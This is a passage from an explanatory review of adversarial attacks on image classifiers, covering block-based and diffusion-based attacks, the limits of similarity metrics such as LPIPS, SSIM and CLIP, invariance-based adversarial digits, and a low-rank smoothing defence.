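Turning blocks upside down also breaks any contour that crosses between blocks. When Burgert and colleagues rotated the squares of a finer, 6-by-6 grid in place, their shape score fell to 0.29. So the same kind of change counts as preserving structure in one study and as destroying local shape in another.

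The attack's perturbations, computed on an 18-layer ResNet, misled seven other networks 92.1% of the time on average, compared with 59.7% for the same procedure without altered copies. Across eight source networks, the attack beat the best earlier method by an average of 14.3 points. When Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on several convolutional networks together, they misled two vision transformers on 94.9% and 99.3% of images.

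They also varied the grid from a single block to 5 by 5. Success rose up to 3 by 3 and then fell slightly. They attribute the fall to smaller blocks making the copies so varied that the search loses direction. The networks may also have begun to misrecognise the copies. Measuring the networks' accuracy on the copies at each grid size would help separate these explanations.

In another comparison, they applied the same alterations to the whole image, as many times as there were blocks. That worked less well, so altering the blocks separately helps. This comparison doesn't show that keeping the blocks in place helps. Testing that would require a version that also moves them.

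*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) compares attacks on face recognition, including one that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. Images made for one face network misled two others 26.3% and 19.6% of the time with a method that kept the blocks in place, and 14.7% and 7.3% of the time with the one that shuffled them. When the images were made for a different network, the two methods performed almost equally. The methods also differ in other ways, and all faces share one layout, so this is only weak evidence that keeping the layout matters.

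Even a clear advantage would be modest evidence about meaning. It would suggest that networks cope better with damaged blocks than with misplaced ones, but it wouldn't show that the blocks' positions carry more information than their contents.

### Leaving the content to an image generator

Several attacks from 2025 use diffusion models, the type of image generator behind the visual anagrams. A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise, and the attacks steer this process towards an image that a chosen network misclassifies. The result can differ greatly from any original image, so the attacks need something other than a limit on pixel changes to preserve the content.

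*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) can generate adversarial images from a written description alone, such as the name of an ImageNet class. The description determines the content, and the program alters the image only while the network still classifies it correctly. If later steps make the classification correct again, the program resumes its changes. ResNet-50, the network the images were made to fool, misclassified 99.2% of them.

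A picture made this way has no original, so its correct label is the class requested in the description. But the picture may not show that class, or a classifier may not recognize it. ResNet-50 gave the requested class for only 72% of the pictures without any attack, even after Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues had removed ambiguous names such as "drake". Some of the 35% to 51% success against other networks must therefore come from mistakes they would have made anyway.

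Huang and Tang copy content from a reference photograph. They compute a map $m$ of the regions that matter most to the attacked network's score for the correct class, with values from 0 to 1. At each step they blend the new picture with an equally noisy version of the reference:

$$x_{\text{blend}} = (1-m)\,x_{\text{new}} + m\,x_{\text{ref}}$$

Where $m$ is near 1, the image stays close to the reference. This preserves the features the network uses, which may not be the ones people use. If the network recognised cats by their fur, the map would preserve the fur and let the outline change.

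Jiang and colleagues first adapt the generator to a single photograph, so that it reproduces the picture even from disturbed noise, and then search for a version of the picture that misleads a network. They separate the steps because, when they pursued both goals at once, giving more weight to similarity weakened the attack. The finished method still has some of this trade-off. The version of the method with the best similarity scores misled other networks 62% of the time, while a less faithful one did so 88% of the time.

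### What the similarity scores measure

All three groups support their claims about content mainly with automatic scores. One of the most common is LPIPS, which compares the internal values $z$ and $z'$ that a network computes for two pictures. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert z^{\,l}_{h,w}-z'^{\,l}_{h,w}\big\rVert_2$$

where $l$ is the layer, $h$ and $w$ give the position, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width. Identical pictures score 0. SSIM, in contrast, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and identical pictures score 1. A third score uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches a description or another picture. FID compares the statistics of two whole collections, so it can't show whether any particular picture kept its subject.

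Wang and colleagues call LPIPS a measure of semantic similarity, but they look for altered copies that differ from the original as much as possible by that measure. Among the five earlier attacks they compared, the one with the most similar copies had an LPIPS of 0.25 and transferred 57.4% of the time, while the one with the least similar copies had an LPIPS of 0.73 and transferred 83.6% of the time. They also require that the alterations not harm the image's meaning, which would conflict with seeking a high LPIPS if LPIPS measured meaning.

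Reported SSIM scores for the same attack can differ widely. Jiang and colleagues report 0.98 for the recolouring method of Bhattad and colleagues, while Huang and Tang report 0.71, possibly because many programs compute SSIM on a greyscale copy, where a colour change that keeps lightness fixed is almost invisible. The two groups may also have used different images and settings.

The scores disagree most clearly with how the images look to people in the results of Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, who also tested two earlier diffusion-based attacks, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff.

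| Pictures | SSIM | CLIP score | Judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM, from descriptions | 0.88 | 0.879 | stable |
| AdvDiffuser, from descriptions | 0.79 | 0.877 | nearly half invalid |
| AdvDiff, from photographs | 0.23 | not given | almost identical to the originals |

The CLIP score hardly separates a method that works from one that ruined nearly half its pictures. By SSIM, the pictures described as almost identical come out far worse than the ruined ones. (That 0.23 is so low that it may be a mistake in the calculation.)

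Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high transfer rates of rival methods on generated pictures are misleading. A network that fails to find a dog in a picture that no longer shows one hasn't made an error. They say a fair comparison would require people to remove the ruined pictures by hand.

### When the label changes and the answer doesn't

So far the worry has been that a picture loses its subject. It can also acquire a new one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes that alter the label people give while the network's answer stays the same. If $O$ is the human label and $f$ the network's answer, then

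$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The image $x^*$ is called an invariance-based adversarial example because the network is too insensitive to a change that matters. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks trained to resist small changes still classified it as a 3.

To make such images automatically, the researchers looked for the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to be closer to it. They also made some by hand. Each attack produced 100 digits, and a change counted as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label.

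| Change to the digits | People gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A limited number of pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Limits of this size were meant to keep an image's correct label from changing. One network was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its answers matched people's on 60% of the digits changed by the automatic attack and 12% of those changed by hand. The proof was sound, but people now read many of these digits differently, so the guaranteed answer was wrong.

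Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on these images, so such robustness does not ensure that a network classifies images as people do.

Pixel distance can be just as bad at measuring whether a photograph's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and, separately, added random noise to the original that changed it by exactly the same distance. The noisy image still showed a goldfinch.

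A better distance would put every picture with the right label closer than any picture with a wrong one:

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1) < \text{dist}(x,x_2) \quad\text{whenever } O(x_1)=O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2)\ne O(x)$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the recognition task itself, because anyone who had it could keep one labelled picture of each class and classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest one.

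LPIPS and the CLIP score are no substitute for human labels. Both depend on neural networks, and a network's similarity scores can be trusted only where the network distinguishes the classes as people do. That can't be assumed when testing whether networks and people use the same cues. The scores are still useful for finding images worth checking, and they may be accurate enough for small, familiar kinds of change.

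The structure patterns of Peng and colleagues do better than pixel distance at preventing an attack from turning a 3 into a 5. That change requires whitening some background pixels while their neighbours stay black, which is forbidden by their rule that pixels of equal value must change by the same amount. The altered digits also provide direct human evidence, which the attacks on brightness lacked. People changed their label when a few strokes moved, so the arrangement of strokes does determine a handwritten digit's meaning, though digits contain little else that could.

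### Smoothing away texture as a defence

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, argue that people recognise objects by global structure, while adversarial noise lies in local texture. Their defence therefore removes fine texture from every training and test image, which should remove the noise and make the network rely on structure.

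Their method treats the image as a table of numbers $X$. It fixes a random half of the pixels as anchors and estimates the rest by solving

$$\min_{\hat X}\; F(\hat X) + \lambda\,C(\hat X) \qquad\text{with } \hat x_{ij}=x_{ij} \text{ at the anchors}$$

It then swaps the two halves and repeats. $C$ sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means a smooth picture. $F$ approximates the table's rank, the number of independent rows.

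Rank is an odd measure of structure. A picture of vertical stripes is pure texture, but its rank is only 1 because all its rows are identical. The maximum rank for a 32-by-32 image is 32, and a single white diagonal line on a black background reaches it despite being pure contour. Reducing the rank would therefore spare the stripes and damage the line. The smoothness term does penalise fine stripes, but it also penalises edges.

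On CIFAR-10, the defended network was 94.0% accurate on ordinary images, slightly better than an undefended network at 93.4%. Under an attack designed to account for the defence, its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 59.8% for ME-Net, the closest earlier defence, and 0% for the undefended network.

The 68.5% may well be too optimistic. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that adaptive attacks had broken several defences that used similar random pre-processing. Zhao and colleagues also ran their iterative attacks for only seven steps.

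Even if the figure holds, it doesn't show that the network has learned to use global structure. Smoothing weakens faint pixel noise whether or not the noise is related to texture, and the defended network could still rely on colour or local shapes.

Not all adversarial changes are in an image's fine detail, which JPEG compression discards. Bhattad and colleagues found that after compression, an ordinary perturbation still misled ResNet-50 on 13% of images, while their recolouring misled it on 43%. The recolouring is smooth and follows the outlines of objects, so much of it survives compression.
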